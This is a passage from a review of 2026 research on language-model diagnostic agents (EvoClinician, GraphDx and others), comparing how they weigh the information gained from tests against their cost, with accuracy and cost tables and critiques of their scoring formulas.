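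*CDPR* (2026) reports that discussion among a panel of language models raised the cost of examinations, because each round reviewed the case again and tended to add tests for confirmation. A much smaller model that learned its testing policy by reinforcement learning had the highest average accuracy in that comparison and the lowest average cost, $23.52. On the hardest set of cases, though, a larger model that ordered more tests was more accurate, at 34 percent against 30 percent.

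*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) argues that free-form requests like those in SDBench are hard for a clinician to audit. It restricts the program to a fixed hierarchy of types of evidence, each with a cost, and learns when to move up to the next type. This restriction also makes the problem more like the one the rules for EIG assume, where the choice is from a short list of tests with prices.

A work-up can be flawed even when the diagnosis is correct and the cost is low. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), 31 language models questioned simulated patients and used clinical tools. The models also had to ask about every required topic, order the required examinations and stay within limits on their actions, and they got no credit for facts that a patient volunteered. These requirements can cover questions that EIG does not account for, such as a question about allergies before the patient is given an X-ray dye.

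### Approximations to gain per cost

Two programs from 2026 return to the idea of dividing information by cost, but without calculating EIG. One of them, *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), works through 915 published cases in a fixed order and uses the ratio to judge tests after each case. A language model reads the transcript, the diagnosis grade and the bill, and labels every question and test as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or a critical error. Another model turns the labels into short rules and stored examples for later cases.

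He and colleagues motivate the labels with a formula:

efficiency = (entropy before − entropy after) / (cost + a small constant)

The constant prevents division by zero. The grading model judges from the text whether an action reduced uncertainty and whether something cheaper would have done as well, without computing the formula. Applying the formula literally would give misleading scores, because it uses the entropy change from the one result that arrived, not the average over possible results. For example, blood test A would get a negative score after a positive result, although that result is the reason to order the biopsy.

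With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, the average grade out of 100 and the average cost in the benchmark's own units were:

| Program | Grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 48.2 | 1,380 |
| EvoTest, which learns from whole cases | 57.9 | 1,605 |
| EvoClinician, labels that ignore cost | 58.6 | 1,510 |
| EvoClinician, labels that include cost | 59.8 | 1,275 |

The program learned to diagnose better by testing more when the labels ignored cost. When the labels included cost, spending fell by 16 percent and the diagnostic grade did not drop. This is the clearest evidence from these systems that a cost term changes behaviour as intended, though it supports only a rough judgement of value for money, not a particular ratio.

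Part of the saving may be specific to the benchmark. When a test is missing from a case file, the simulated laboratory returns "not available". Nori and colleagues abandoned this reply because it gave clues. In one published example, the program requested a neurological examination for a patient who had been dizzy for 18 years. The file had none, so the grading model labelled the request inefficient, and the program added a rule not to request examinations that are not on record. In a real clinic, a neurological examination is a cheap and sensible step for such a patient.

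Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, calculate a score before each test. A language model first builds a map that links diseases to symptoms and findings, and findings to the tests that reveal them. It grades each finding as a hallmark of a disease, common, rare or practically impossible, and gives every test a level of cost and of invasiveness. The program scores each disease by how well it matches the findings so far. It then values each unknown finding by

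value = Σ |score of disease| × |weight of finding in disease| + α × variance of the weights

where the sum and the variance cover the leading diseases and α is a constant. A test's score is the total value of the findings it can reveal, adjusted for how well it reveals them, divided by 1 + cost × invasiveness.

The variance is a reasonable stand-in for information, since a finding that is typical of one leading disease and rare in another will separate them. The first term is a poor stand-in. If fever is equally common in the two leading diseases, asking about it cannot tell them apart, so its EIG is zero, but the first term is positive and grows as the diseases become more likely. Multiplying cost by invasiveness in the denominator also has a weakness, because a test with almost no monetary cost gets almost no penalty, however invasive it is.

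Tan and colleagues tested GraphDx on 200 cases from medical examination questions (MedQA) and 200 from hospital records (MIMIC-IV), with three underlying models. Each cell gives the share of successful diagnoses and the average cost of tests:

| Model and cases | Plain prompt | MAI-DxO | GraphDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, MedQA | 68%, $1,063 | 75%, $2,460 | 89%, $537 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MIMIC-IV | 57%, $737 | 45%, $1,497 | 83%, $341 |
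| Kimi-k2, MedQA | 67%, $1,457 | 64%, $2,221 | 93%, $1,156 |
| Kimi-k2, MIMIC-IV | 54%, $1,041 | 45%, $957 | 79%, $658 |
| Llama-3.3, MedQA | 66%, $1,857 | 50%, $3,029 | 88%, $1,066 |
| Llama-3.3, MIMIC-IV | 50%, $1,164 | 31%, $1,820 | 82%, $712 |

In five of the six comparisons, GraphDx was more accurate and cheaper than both alternatives, and MAI-DxO cost far more. In the sixth, GraphDx was still cheaper by about 300 dollars. MAI-DxO did worse than a plain prompt in five of the six comparisons and cost more in five. Nori and colleagues had instead found that MAI-DxO improved accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. Tan and colleagues suggest that MAI-DxO's panel needs a model that follows complicated instructions well, and that the clutter in real hospital notes confused its debates. The cases also differ in that SDBench's journal cases reward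 a long search for rare diseases, while many hospital patients have common ones.

In a further experiment with Llama-3.3 on the MedQA cases, the program succeeded in 77.5 percent of cases at a cost of 1,286 dollars when it used the map but did not score diseases and tests. Adding the scoring raised success to 88.3 percent and lowered the cost to 1,066 dollars. The experiment added the scoring of diseases and the ratio for tests together, so it does not show how much the ratio contributed.

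The dollar figures are estimates by a language model. Medical experts checked 143 of them, and the experts' figures correlated well with the model's (0.89) but differed by 226 dollars on average, which is large next to a total bill of 341 dollars. The map can also rank only the diseases it contains. Tan and colleagues tested GraphDx with DeepSeek-V3 on hospital cases whose true disease they had left out of the map. It still scored 7.65 out of 10 for diagnosis, compared with 6.66 for the plain prompt, and its tests cost 575 dollars instead of 743.
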